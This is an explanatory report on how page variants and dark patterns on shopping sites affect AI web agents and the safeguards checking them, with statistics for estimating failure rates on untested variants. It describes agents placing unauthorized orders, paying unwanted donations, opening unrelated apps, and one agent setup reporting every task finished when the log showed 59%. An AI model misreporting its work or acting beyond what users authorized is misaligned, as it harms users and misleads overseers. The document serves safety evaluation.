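Testing all the safeguards together can hide a broken one. With the renamed button, the agent would probably ask the user, so the test would record no unauthorized order and the developer wouldn't notice that the rule had stopped working. If a later version of the model asked less often, the rule wouldn't block the orders it placed without asking. An evaluator therefore has to test each safeguard alone as well as in combination.

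### How much agents vary from one version to another

In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how changes in design and content affect what agents can do. The researchers, most of them at Meta, built six simple apps: a to-do list, a calendar, a messenger, a map, a shop and a code editor. Text files set the colors, fonts and content, so one person can produce thousands of versions.

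The main experiment used eight variants: the default, a dark theme, a black-and-white theme, a hard-to-read script font, a German translation, and three that added long, misleading or adversarial text, such as a banner stating that the task was already complete. Seven agents attempted fifteen short tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to the to-do list, in more than 10,000 runs. A run succeeded only if all of the app's data matched the intended result, so an agent that added "buy milk" but deleted another item would fail.

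Agents' success rates were fairly stable when they repeated a task on one version of a site, but varied much more across versions. For three of the smaller models, the standard deviation across versions was more than twice that within a version. Kimi-VL, a small model, varied the most. On tasks it completed on at least one version, it succeeded 63% of the time on its best version and 4% on its worst. Over all fifteen tasks, its success rate ranged from 29% with the black-and-white theme to 2% in German.

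Among the agents that could do most of the tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o had the completion rate that varied least, from 78% to 84%, when it received the page's text along with a screenshot. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 ranged from 69% to 82%. LLaVA, a small model, varied by only four percentage points, but that isn't reassuring because it never completed more than 4% of the tasks.

Even the steadier agents varied a good deal on single tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 forwarded a message correctly in 20% of runs with the dark theme and in 100% with long descriptions, though each figure comes from only a few runs. The hardest variant also differed between agents: the German one was Kimi-VL's joint worst and Claude's best. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the variants that are difficult for one agent will be difficult for another.

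The evaluator's own settings can also change the results. UI-TARS, which works only from screenshots, completed 41% of tasks on the default version and 5% with the dark theme. In a separate comparison of screen sizes, it completed 6% with the dark theme on a 1920 × 1080 screen but 61% on a 1280 × 720 screen, so an evaluator who tested only on the smaller screen would have missed almost all of the problem.

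Several of these versions are more unusual than a shop would normally try, so Ullrich and colleagues also tested three of the web's most popular fonts, three popular color schemes and translations into German, French and Spanish. GPT-4o with page text added items to the to-do list in every run on every version. UI-TARS did the same except with the Roboto font, where it succeeded in only a third of runs. Most ordinary changes made no difference to these agents on an easy task, but a font change that looks harmless to a person caused UI-TARS to fail most of its runs.

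The experiment did not include a safeguard, and a drop in task success doesn't necessarily mean more harm, since a stuck agent may never place an order. Actions outside the task are more worrying. One small model, Qwen2.5-VL, opened an app unrelated to its task in 3% of runs on the default version and in 45% with adversarial text. On a real site, an agent that did this could change something the user never mentioned.

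### Changing one control or one item

A dark theme or a translation changes the whole page, which makes it hard to tell what caused an agent to fail. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) allows narrower comparisons on six imitation sites in Russian, including a grocery service, a hotel search and a train ticket shop. The researchers wrote 65 tasks by hand and made 87 variants from 25 of them. In 82 of the variants, they replaced exactly one control. For example, a hotel guest counter can be a pop-up, a pair of plus and minus buttons, a drop-down menu or a row of buttons.

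The instruction and the scoring stay the same. Every version of the guest counter sends the same record to the site's log when the agent chooses two guests, and the scoring software looks only at the log. This makes it possible to measure an agent's sensitivity to a control as

gap = success rate on the original tasks − success rate on their variants

If an agent completed 80% of the original tasks and 65% of their variants, misunderstood instructions would be unlikely to explain the 15-percentage-point gap, because the instructions had not changed.

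WebPageBench's first release does not report such gaps. Its leaderboard covers 24 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, but each score averages the originals and the variants. The release does show why an evaluator should rely on a site's log instead of the agent's account. One combination reported finishing every task, but it had finished only 59% of them according to the log.

Small visual changes can also affect which item an agent chooses. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed the appearance or position of the first item on saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and the news site NPR, without changing the item's text. They then counted how often four models clicked on it, with 50 runs for each variant. A colored background raised the item's share of clicks by 11.7 percentage points on average. OpenAI's computer-use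 model chose the item in 36% of runs on the original pages, about 50% with an orange background and 6% when the item was in a sidebar. Changes to fonts and text color had no consistent effect.

Shops routinely test this kind of change, so the study by Yu and colleagues is the closest of these experiments to ordinary A/B tests. It includes no safeguard, but it suggests a weakness in confirmation requests. If the user asked for a laptop and the agent picked one because of its orange background, the request would accurately name the laptop and its price. The user would have to look at the alternatives to see that it was a poor choice.

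### One set of safety rules on seven kinds of page

The evidence on safeguards comes mostly from dark patterns, designs that steer people toward choices they might not otherwise make. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, the source of the cart rule described earlier, introduces WebDecept, a tool that inserts them into an imitation shop. Each of its 45 shopping tasks appears under seven conditions. Four show a pop-up or a banner, with either a standard message or one written for the user's task. In the fifth, a link leads somewhere unexpected. The sixth adds a donation to the cart, and the seventh, called price drift, raises the total 20% above the correct amount.

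The researchers gave each agent the same shopping tasks and written safety rules in all seven conditions, so that only the page differed. GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, took no unsafe action in the pop-up and banner conditions. It failed in 11% of the runs that reached the altered page in the donation condition, and in 100% of such runs in the redirected-link and price-drift conditions, even though the rules explicitly required it to check that the total equaled the items plus shipping and taxes.

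The rules helped considerably, since the agent paid the unwanted donation every time when it had only a general warning that websites might be untrustworthy. But the share of donation tasks it completed fell from 53% with the warning to 9% with the rules, apparently because it usually stopped instead of removing the donation.

GPT-5.1 never noticed a total that was 20% too high, but it failed much less often when the total was 50% or 100% too high. A test with an obvious overcharge would make the rule look more reliable than it is for small ones. The wording of pop-ups mattered less than the size of the overcharge. With the safety rules, GPT-4o clicked on 6% of promotional pop-ups, 11% of fake update notices and none of the fake error messages.

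### When a correct click has an unauthorized effect

A donation in the cart is hard to handle because the agent's next step is correct. *Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) describes the same problem with a warranty. A user asks an agent to buy a product, the shop adds a warranty to the cart, and the agent clicks "checkout". A safeguard that only judges whether the click fits the task will approve it, because the user asked for a purchase, but on this page the click also buys the warranty. Blocking the click would stop both the warranty and the purchase.

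Their safeguard, Veer, tries to fix the page before the click. For each action the agent proposes, it computes

P(a, S, U) → (c, y)

where a is the action, S is the relevant state of the page, U is what the user authorized, c is the predicted consequence, and y is a verdict: authorized, unauthorized or uncertain. The state S includes facts from earlier pages, such as a box that the agent left ticked two steps ago. Veer takes U only from the user's instruction and must quote the words that grant each permission, so a shop can't add a permission by writing it on the page.

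If the verdict is "unauthorized," Veer records what must change and what must stay the same, such as the product already in the cart. It plans the clicks, makes them one at a time, and checks the page after each one. Then it returns control to the agent. In one test, replacing these repairs with simple blocking cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 86% to 51%.

Yang and colleagues compared Veer with other safeguards on WebDecept, using GPT-5.6-Luna, a 2026 model. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the deception succeeded.

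| Safeguard | Pop-ups and banners (four conditions) | Donation in cart | Redirected link | Price drift | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 82.2 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 37.5 |
| Written warning | 1.7 | 22.2 | 80.0 | 77.8 | 26.7 |
| Guardrail (a model warns about each page) | 1.7 | 28.9 | 48.9 | 2.2 | 12.4 |
| VIGIL (checks each action against the task) | 1.1 | 11.1 | 26.7 | 24.4 | 9.5 |
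| SafePred (predicts each action's consequences) | 2.8 | 86.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 38.1 |
| Veer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Average failure rates make the safeguards look much better than their rates under the worst condition do. Apart from Veer, the compared setups failed in 9.5% to 38.1% of runs on average, but in 26.7% to 86.7% under their worst condition. Veer failed in 0.3% of runs on average and 2.2% under its worst condition. An evaluator who tested only pop-ups and banners would have measured a failure rate below 3% for every setup, including the one with no safeguard.

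The safeguards also fail on different pages. The guardrail caught nearly every price drift but missed almost half of the redirected links. The written warning helped on the donation page but did little against price drift or redirected links. A developer who tested only the price-drift page would greatly prefer the guardrail, even though the warning did slightly better on the donation page.

VIGIL's failure rate is low partly because the agent completed only 10% of the tasks with it, compared with 48% without a safeguard and 41% with Veer. The results may also favor Veer because Veer's developers ran the comparison and had to adapt the other safeguards to the benchmark. VIGIL, for example, was a defense against malicious instructions in the output of an agent's tools before they applied it to shopping pages.

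Veer did less well on TrickyArena, a set of imitation shopping, news, music and health sites. When each task had one dark pattern, the deception succeeded in 4.5% of runs with Veer and 29.5% without a safeguard. But every safeguard, including Veer, failed in all three runs on one confusing news page, so Veer's failure rate in its worst condition on TrickyArena was 100%. A safeguard can also cause a failure. In one music task, the agent never shared data without a safeguard, but a written warning led it to do so in all three runs.

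TrickyArena also contains something close to an A/B test. Its shop presents one premium membership offer in nine versions that differ in their code, images or button placement. Yang and colleagues ran four tasks on each version with eight setups, one without a safeguard and seven with different safeguards. On the version labeled "Code Change Images", 13 of the 32 runs ended badly, compared with 3 of the 256 runs on the other eight versions. SafePred failed all four tasks on that version and none on the others.

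The comparison has only four tasks, so the rates are very rough. The cause is also unclear, because two other versions with changed images produced only one failure in 64 runs. Still, the comparison suggests that changing how a site builds an offer, without changing the offer, can determine whether a safeguard works. An evaluator who received one of the nine versions at random would have had an eight in nine chance of seeing almost no failures.

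Agents did worse when a page had several patterns. When two to four appeared together, at least one succeeded in 54% of runs without a safeguard and 15% with Veer. These figures don't show that the patterns reinforce each other, because the tasks differed from those with a single pattern and more patterns give an agent more chances to fail. Still, a visitor in several experiments at once may face a higher total risk than separate tests of each experiment would suggest.

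Veer can only act on what the page reveals. Yang and colleagues say it doesn't cover effects that depend entirely on hidden server settings. For example, it wouldn't cover saved-card ordering if nothing on the page showed that one click completes the purchase.

### Pages that change without trying to deceive

Dark patterns push agents toward a mistake. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) uses ordinary instructions, and the danger comes from what else is on the computer. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history. In the changed version, the browser also contains history from other sites, so deleting everything is quicker but destroys data the user wanted to keep. *OSGuard* includes 45 such tasks, made from 40 that the agent could already complete, and each still has a safe solution.

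The agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 28 of the 45 changed tasks safely. In the other 17 (37.8%), it did what the user asked but also caused harm. The researchers then added a checking model, the one that had scored best in a separate test of single actions. Harmful completions fell only to 15 (33.3%). The checker led the agent to correct one mistake and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that would have succeeded.

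The test of single actions gives a partial explanation. The checker correctly classified 100% of actions from the unchanged tasks, but only 50% of those from the changed tasks. All 49 actions from the unchanged tasks were acceptable, so a checker that approved everything would also have scored 100% on them. The 50% figure is more informative because 21 of the 58 actions from the changed tasks were unsafe and another six were irrelevant. OSGuard uses desktop programs, so its rates don't carry over to shopping sites, but it shows that a test on ordinary pages can be almost useless for measuring a checker's ability to catch harm.

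*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on clean and altered versions of 207 web and mobile tasks. The altered versions added 42 kinds of everyday annoyances, such as pop-ups that cover a button, slow loading and inconsistent labels. Six agents used GPT-5.5 and the seventh used Claude Opus 4.8. All seven completed fewer tasks on the altered pages, with relative losses between 13.8% and 78.6%. An overall score for safe behavior also fell. This is some of the most direct evidence that pages can make agents less safe even when nobody intends to deceive them.

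Agents also took different steps on the two versions of a task, even when they completed both. Turning one run into the other would have required changing about four-fifths as many steps as there were in the clean run. Some of this difference is chance, since an agent rarely repeats its exact steps even on an unchanged page. But a rule tied to a particular step can fail if the agent reaches the same result another way.

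AgentHijack, a related benchmark, adds nine kinds of common fault to desktop tasks. According to a comparison by Wu and colleagues, it and three other benchmarks of realistic disturbances measure whether agents finish their tasks but not whether they act safely. The benchmarks in the comparison that do measure safety mostly use deceptive or otherwise risky pages. Little work has therefore tested whether agents act safely under ordinary variation.

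### From researchers' variants to real experiments

None of the studies reviewed here tested the same safeguard on different variants that a real site was serving at the same time. The argument that real variants matter for safeguards relies on studies of imitation sites, saved pages and desktop programs, and on what is known about the experiments companies run.

Ordinary experiments may well matter less than these results suggest. Most change a headline, a picture or a color, and GPT-4o with page text handled every popular font and color scheme in the to-do test. A shop that wants to keep its customers is unlikely to add 20% to the total without explanation. WebDecept's designers chose its pages because they are dangerous, so the failure rates of 80% or more are not estimates for an average checkout.

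Many real sites use deceptive designs, however. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* cites a European Commission check that found manipulative practices on 148 of 399 online shops. Amazon's experiments with Prime, described earlier, changed the wording and prominence of a membership offer, much as TrickyArena does. Some real variants will therefore resemble the researchers' harder pages, even if most do not.

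The benchmarks also leave out changes that could be worse than the ones they test. WebDecept alters messages, links, carts and totals but keeps the checkout steps the same. In the walkthrough at the start of this section, the one-page checkout, saved-card ordering and the missing confirmation window all change when a click becomes a purchase. A company could test any of them to make buying more convenient, without meaning to mislead anyone. None of the studies above reports a safeguard's failure rate under these changes, so it would be a mistake to treat the failure rates under deceptive conditions as an upper limit.

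The evidence shows that a safeguard's failure rate can differ from one page to another. It is too weak to estimate how large the difference typically is between two real variants, so an evaluator has to measure it for the particular site, agent and safeguard.

### Whether stronger models narrow the gap

Newer models handle some pages better, which lowers their average failure rate. On WebDecept, with only the general warning, GPT-4o fell for 53% of standard pop-ups and 83% of personalized ones, while GPT-5.1 fell for 0% and 2%. The average failure rate across all seven conditions dropped from 67% to 43%. But both models failed every time with the donation, the redirected link and the price drift, so the worst-case failure rate stayed at 100% and the difference between easy and hard pages became clearer.

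GPT-5.6-Luna, tested in 2026 without a safeguard, shows much the same pattern. Its failure rates on the three hard conditions are slightly below 100%, but the two studies calculated failure rates differently. Yang and colleagues divided by all 45 tasks, including any in which the agent never reached the altered page, while the original benchmark excluded such runs.

Models released later in 2026 may do better. GPT-6 Astra made far fewer unauthorized transactions than GPT-5.6 Sol in the OpenAI tests described earlier, but the improvement could be similar on every page, or a few pages could be as dangerous as before.

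A good safeguard can reduce the gap without a new model, as Veer did on WebDecept with GPT-5.6-Luna. The software around the model probably matters too, because losses in RealGUINoise varied widely even though six of the seven agents used the same model. A developer therefore can't assume that all products built on a strong model will be equally steady.

Some failures should become rarer as models improve. A model that checks arithmetic reliably can detect that a total is 20% too high, and one that reads the whole cart can find a donation. Better models help less with one-click ordering, where the page may contain nothing to detect.

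## What a test result can claim about untested variants

A site may serve dozens of variants of its checkout, and an evaluator will usually see only a few of them. If a test samples visitors in the right way, a few simple formulas can put an upper bound on the harm the unopened pages could be causing, though no calculation can show what an agent does on a page it never opened.

### Average risk and worst-case risk

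Each variant v has an exposure share w(v), its share of the agent's real sessions, and a failure rate p(v). The average risk is the sum of w(v) times p(v) over all variants:

average risk = Σ w(v) × p(v)

The worst-case risk is the largest p(v), however rare that variant is.

The two can be very far apart. Suppose a shop has three checkouts:

| Variant | Exposure share | Failure rate | Failures in 100,000 sessions |
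|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 90 |
| B | 9% | 1% | 90 |
| C | 1% | 40% | 400 |

The average risk is 580 failures in 100,000 sessions, or 0.58%, and the worst-case risk is 40%. Variant C appears in one session in a hundred but causes about 69% of the failures. An evaluator whose account gets variant A will measure a failure rate of about 0.1%, roughly a sixth of the average risk and a four-hundredth of the worst-case risk.

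Engineers have long used the same sum for ordinary software. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, explains that they add up the probabilities of the inputs on which the program fails. They call the full list of input probabilities the operational profile. Two people can run the same program and experience very different reliability because one often triggers a fault and the other rarely does.

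A web agent's average risk therefore applies to a particular group of users. If the shop shows variant C mainly to returning customers, an agent product used by many returning customers might have exposure shares of 86%, 9% and 5%. Its average risk would be 2.2%, almost four times as high, even though the agent, safeguards and pages are the same.

### Why a thousand runs can count as three

Because a site usually keeps serving the same variant to one account, repeated runs on that account tend to succeed or fail together.

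Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview many people in one village. They measure it with the design effect, which Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives for groups of equal size. With accounts in place of villages or herds, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of runs on each account and r is the correlation between runs on the same account. More precisely, r is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between accounts. If every account has the same failure rate, r is 0. If the agent always fails on some accounts and never fails on the others, r is 1. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would carry about the same information about the average.

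In one of Stevenson's examples, an aid project estimates how many households still use the cooking stoves it donated. Each village has 75 households and r is 0.20, so the design effect is 15.8. Visiting all 75 households in a village provides about as much information as visiting five households chosen at random from the whole province.

If r = 0.3, 1,000 test runs on one account have a design effect of 1 + 999 × 0.3 = 300.7, so they give about as much information as three independent runs. Adding more runs on that account barely helps, because the total can never exceed the equivalent of 1/r, or about 3.3, independent runs. Spreading the 1,000 runs over 100 accounts, with 10 on each, lowers the design effect to 3.7 and makes them equivalent to about 270 independent runs.

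A correlation (r) of 0.3 is realistic for the kind of risk in the table. For variants A, B and C with persistent assignment, r is 0.27. It is 0.57 for the grocery site described earlier, where the agent orders without asking in 60% of sessions on a tenth of the accounts and never on the rest.

Agent studies have measured a slightly different correlation, the one between repeated runs on the same question. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran two OpenAI models with web search 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tools. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and question difficulty. Repeated agent runs can therefore be far from independent, but these figures don't measure how much a shop's accounts differ.

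Mustahsan and colleagues also explain how to divide a fixed budget. In their formula, with accounts in place of questions, the variance of the measured average is

variance = (variance between accounts) / (number of accounts) + (variance within accounts) / (total runs)

If the total number of runs is fixed, only the first term can change, and it shrinks as the number of accounts grows. The most precise plan is therefore to use a different account for every run. But creating an account with a saved card and an order history can cost much more than another run, so the cheapest plan that is precise enough may have several runs per account.

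An evaluator with only one account can't make the correction, because one account can't reveal r. If the agent fails once in 1,000 runs, it may fail at that rate on every account, in which case r is 0. But the data would look the same if the account had variant A from the table and one account in a hundred had variant C. A second account helps only a little, since it would probably get variant A too.

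### The chance of missing a variant

If a variant has an exposure share of w, the chance that n independent visitor profiles all miss it is

chance of missing = (1 − w)ⁿ

An evaluator therefore needs 59 independent profiles for a 95% chance of seeing a variant with a 5% share, and 299 for a variant with a 1% share. The next table applies this formula and the design effect to four ways of allocating 1,000 runs, with r = 0.3.

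| Accounts | Runs on each | Equivalent independent runs | Chance of missing a 1% variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3 | 99% |
| 10 | 100 | 33 | 90% |
| 100 | 10 | 270 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | Less than 0.01% |

The formula holds only if the site assigns a variant separately to each profile. A hundred accounts used from one browser count as a hundred draws if the experiment hashes the account number, but as only one if it hashes the browser's cookie. Targeting rules can also make the formula useless, because w is zero for any variant that the rules keep from the test accounts.

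A site may also have many rare variants. If it has 20 variants with a 1% share each, 299 profiles give a 95% chance of seeing any particular one, but only about a 36% chance of seeing all 20. Seeing all 20 with 95% probability takes almost 600 profiles.

An evaluator can see a dangerous variant without seeing a failure, because the agent handles variant C correctly in 60% of sessions. With one run on each account, the chance that a given run gets variant C and fails is 0.01 × 0.40, or 0.4%. The evaluator therefore needs 748 accounts for a 95% chance of at least one such failure, compared with 299 for a 95% chance of seeing variant C at all. Veterinarians make a similar allowance when they test a herd for disease, because their tests miss some infected animals.

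Running the test five times on each account reduces the number of accounts needed from 748 to 324, because five runs on an account with variant C have a 92% chance of producing at least one failure (1 − 0.6⁵). The number of runs rises from 748 to 1,620, but if an account costs $5 to set up and a run costs 50 cents, the total cost falls from $4,114 to $2,430.

Persistent assignment becomes an advantage once a failure occurs, because the evaluator can return to the same account and run the test another 50 times while the experiment lasts. If the agent fails in 20 of those runs, the failure rate on that variant is probably between 26% and 55%.

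### What zero failures can rule out

Many safeguard tests end without a failure, but that doesn't mean the failure rate is zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article in the medical journal *BMJ*, made this point to surgeons who reported series of operations without a death. By the rule of three, if n independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

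The rule follows from the formula for missing a variant. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, because at any higher rate n clean runs would be even less likely. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a limit of 1% requires 299 clean trials and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. Finding a 1% variant also takes 299 trials because both calculations solve 0.99ⁿ = 0.05.

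The grocery example from the start shows how the rule can mislead. The evaluator's 200 clean runs on one account gave an upper limit of 1.5% on the failure rate, but the average rate across all users was 6%. The limit was correct for the checkout page that account received, because runs on that page could be independent of each other, but it was wrong for the site as a whole.

Suppose instead that the evaluator runs the agent 10 times on each of 100 independent accounts, without a failure. Kaur warns against putting the 270 equivalent runs into the rule and reporting a limit of 1.1%, because the design effect describes the precision of an average and does not turn dependent runs into a smaller number of independent ones. The evaluator could use a statistical model that includes the correlation, but counting accounts is simpler and more cautious. None of the 100 accounts had a failure, so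 the share of accounts that would fail at least once in 10 runs is probably below 3%. The average failure rate per run can't be higher than that share, so the 3% limit applies to it too.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh (2026)* describes a test with a similar choice of unit. The researchers checked whether an evaluation method would accept a false signal. It accepted none in 20 components, so the upper limit on the rate of false acceptance is 13.9% by the exact formula. (The rule of three gives 15%, which is a little too high for a sample this small.) Splitting the components by test condition gave 54 combinations and a limit of 5.4%, but the researchers based their conclusion on the 20 components. They also state that the limit doesn't cover types of component they never tested.

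A limit can be hard to interpret if the report doesn't state what was counted. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Anthropic tested 328 harmful prompts, took five responses to each (1,640 in total), and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a failure rate per prompt, but users receive individual responses, and readers can't calculate the rate per response without knowing how many of the 1,640 were harmful. Likewise, readers can't work out an agent's failure rate per session from a report that it "failed on 4 of 328 accounts".

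### What a clean test implies for rare variants

In drug trials, researchers also apply the rule of three to subgroups such as older patients, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. An evaluator who can tell the variants apart can likewise calculate a separate limit for each one. If 1,000 clean runs on separate accounts include 900 with variant A, 90 with variant B and 10 with variant C, the upper limits on the failure rate are about 0.3%, 3.3% and 26%. The data therefore can't exclude a failure rate of one in four on variant C, even though the overall limit is 0.3%.

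Even if the evaluator can't tell the variants apart, the average still puts a limit on each one. A variant contributes w(v) × p(v) to the average risk and can't contribute more than the whole, so

p(v) ≤ (average risk) / w(v)

If the average risk is below 0.3%, a variant with a 10% share can fail in at most 3% of its sessions, and one with a 1% share in at most 30%. A variant with a share of 0.3% or less could fail in every session. In general, n clean runs on independent profiles put no useful limit on the failure rate of variants with a share below 3/n.

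All these limits assume that the test profiles get each variant about as often as real users do. Kaur shows that without some link between the two frequencies, a test with no failures puts no limit on failures in use. In the extreme case, every real user could get a checkout that no test account can receive, and the agent could fail there every time.

The exposure shares in the test don't have to match the real ones exactly if the evaluator knows the real ones. Zhao notes that testers can run failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use and correct for this afterwards. An evaluator could run the agent 500 times on each of variants A, B and C, then multiply each variant's measured failure rate by its real exposure share and add the results. Without that correction, the estimated failure rate would be about 14%, the plain average of 0.1%, 1% and 40%.

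### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

Evaluators of language models face a similar choice when they ask a model a fixed set of questions. They can report how well it answers those questions, or estimate how well it would answer others like them. A February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), distinguishes the two. In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues define benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set, and generalized accuracy as performance on all the questions that could have been in that set.

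Estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy may be almost identical, but generalized accuracy is less certain because the benchmark contains only a sample of the possible questions. *New Report*, NIST's summary, notes that one model can be significantly better than another in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Similarly, a developer can measure a safeguard's failure rate on the test pages very precisely and still know little about its failure rate on all the pages that users' agents receive.

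Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models, which separate the variation between questions from the variation between repeated answers to the same question. In their tests of 22 language models on three question benchmarks, this method often gave narrower uncertainty ranges than simpler methods, though it relies on more assumptions.

An average score doesn't show how much questions differ in difficulty or how much the answers to each question vary, so it is useful to measure these separately. The tested models averaged about 83% on both of two sets of questions, one about simple data tables and the other about whether logical statements are valid. They answered each table question fairly consistently, but some were much harder than others. The logic questions differed less in difficulty, but the answers to each one varied more. Similarly, a 1%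 safeguard failure rate may mean that the agent occasionally fails on every page, or that it nearly always fails on one page in a hundred.

### Adding variants to the model

An evaluator could use the same kind of model for web pages by adding a term for the variant. This is an extension of NIST's method, since Keller and colleagues studied only question benchmarks. For a run on task t and variant v, the model could be

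log[p / (1 − p)] = μ + T(t) + V(v)

The left side is the log-odds of a failure, a scale on which effects can be added without predicting a probability below 0 or above 1. On the right, μ is the log-odds for a typical task on a typical page, T(t) is the extra difficulty of the task, and V(v) is the extra danger of the variant. V is a random effect, so the tested variants are treated as a sample from a larger group, and the model estimates how widely that group varies. The variant effects are usually assumed to follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ.

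Suppose the evaluator finds that μ is −5 and σ is 1.5. For a typical task, the failure rate on a typical variant is 0.7%. On a variant two standard deviations worse, the log-odds are −5 + 2 × 1.5 = −2, which is a failure rate of 12%. The average over all variants, if each is equally common, is about 1.8%, which is higher than the rate on a typical variant because the bad pages raise the average more than the good pages lower it. The model therefore lets the evaluator estimate failure rates on untested pages, which a separate failure rate for each tested page would not.

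Random effects serve a similar purpose in military testing, where they can account for day-to-day differences in a system's performance and still let testers generalize beyond the few days of the test, according to Mobility Engineering's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*. *Few Trials, Many Metrics (2026)* is closer to the problem of variants. It uses a related model to estimate how much an AI system's performance varies between configurations, such as different templates for the same prompt, when there is money for only a few trials.

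If the evaluator can't tell which variant an account received, the statistical model can include a term for the account instead. That term combines the effects of everything that stays the same on one account, such as its experiments, saved cards and order history, so the evaluator can estimate how much results differ between accounts but can't tell which of these factors caused the difference.

An estimate of σ is imprecise when it is based on few variants. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied mixed-effects models to agent benchmarks to test whether the choice of scaffold, the software that connects a language model to its tools, changes which model ranks highest. One of the benchmarks, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on websites, but its data included only two scaffolds. On a scale where 1 means that two scaffolds rank the models identically, the estimate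 was 0.15, with a plausible range from 0.004 to 0.58.

Hardy and colleagues calculated that even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the benchmark's model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. Similarly, if an evaluator tests an agent with two accounts, another thousand shopping tasks would give a better estimate of the agent's performance on those accounts but almost no information about its performance on others.

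Assuming a bell curve across variants is also risky for safeguards. Variants A and B have failure rates of 0.1% and 1%. A model fitted to only these two could assign almost no probability to a page with a 40% failure rate, even though a company could create one by removing a single confirmation step. Mixed models are therefore more useful for estimating average risk than worst-case risk.

### Whether the average or the worst variant should decide

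In the three-checkout example, the developer should fix variant C first under either measure, because it has the highest failure rate and causes the most failures. But if C appeared in 0.1% of sessions instead of 1%, it would cause only 40 failures in 100,000 sessions, compared with about 90 each for A and B. The developer would then fix A or B first to reduce average risk, but would still start with C to reduce worst-case risk.

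Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, as described by Zhao, supports using the average. It found that about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of these faults prevents one failure every 50 years, while removing just one that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many. A developer who always fixes the worst page first could likewise spend months on pages that almost nobody sees.

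Worst-case risk is also hard to measure. Nobody can list every page a site might serve, so the reported figure is the failure rate on the worst page the evaluator found. An evaluator who searches longer will usually report a higher figure for the same safeguard. Worst-case risk may also not help a developer choose between safeguards. On one news page described earlier, every safeguard failed in every run, so they all had a worst-case failure rate of 100%, though some did much better than others on other pages.

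The first argument for the worst variant is that the risk falls unevenly on users. With persistent assignment, most users in the example have a risk of 0.1% per session, while one in a hundred has a risk of 40%. The average of 0.58% is useful to the company that runs the agent, but it doesn't describe the risk to any of these users.

The share of visitors who see each variant can also change overnight. If the shop extends variant C to 10% of visitors, the average risk rises from 0.58% to about 4.2%, and it rises to 40% when everyone sees C. An evaluator who had reported the failure rate on C separately would have warned the developer before the rollout.

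Some safety researchers reject averages on broader grounds. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research (2026)* argues that a system can have excellent average performance and still fail rarely but severely. It notes that nuclear regulators require several independent layers of protection rather than judging a reactor by its expected outcome. The analogy is weak for an agent that can only get a grocery order wrong, but an agent that can empty a company's bank account or delete its customer records needs more than a good average.

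Much of the disagreement is about whether money can make up for the harm. If the developer refunds every mistaken purchase, it can treat failures as an insurer treats claims, and the average cost is the right basis for most decisions. But a refund can't restore deleted family photos or take back a message to an employer, and the fact that 99% of users were safe doesn't help the person harmed. Similarly, *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes that evaluators classify any irreversible consequence as serious, even if a safeguard makes it unlikely, and not let business benefits outweigh an outright prohibition. The framework still needs testing.

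For purchases that users can return, average risk is a reasonable basis for choosing safeguards and deciding what to fix first. For irreversible actions, a developer should also set a maximum failure rate for every variant shown to more than a minimum share of visitors. Without that minimum, the requirement would be untestable, because no evaluator can find every page. The rarest pages remain uncovered, so the most harmful actions also need a control that doesn't depend on the page, such as a payment limit that the bank enforces.

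Checking that an agent meets a requirement on every variant can take many runs when the accounts are random. Suppose a developer wants to show that the agent fails in less than 5% of sessions on every variant with a share of at least 1%, without identifying the variants. The developer would have to show that the average risk is below 0.05%, which takes about 6,000 clean runs on separate profiles. An evaluator who could send the agent straight to one of these variants would need only about 60 clean runs to show that the failure rate there is below 5%.

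## Choosing which variants to test

An evaluator can send an agent straight to variants selected by settable factors, which the evaluator controls, such as the country, the device and whether the agent logs in. For example, the evaluator can test the German mobile checkout by opening the German site on a phone. The evaluator cannot directly choose variants selected by assigned factors, which the site controls, such as the arm of a hidden experiment or a place in a staged rollout. If the site gives a checkout to a random 1% of accounts, the evaluator has to keep creating accounts until one receives it.

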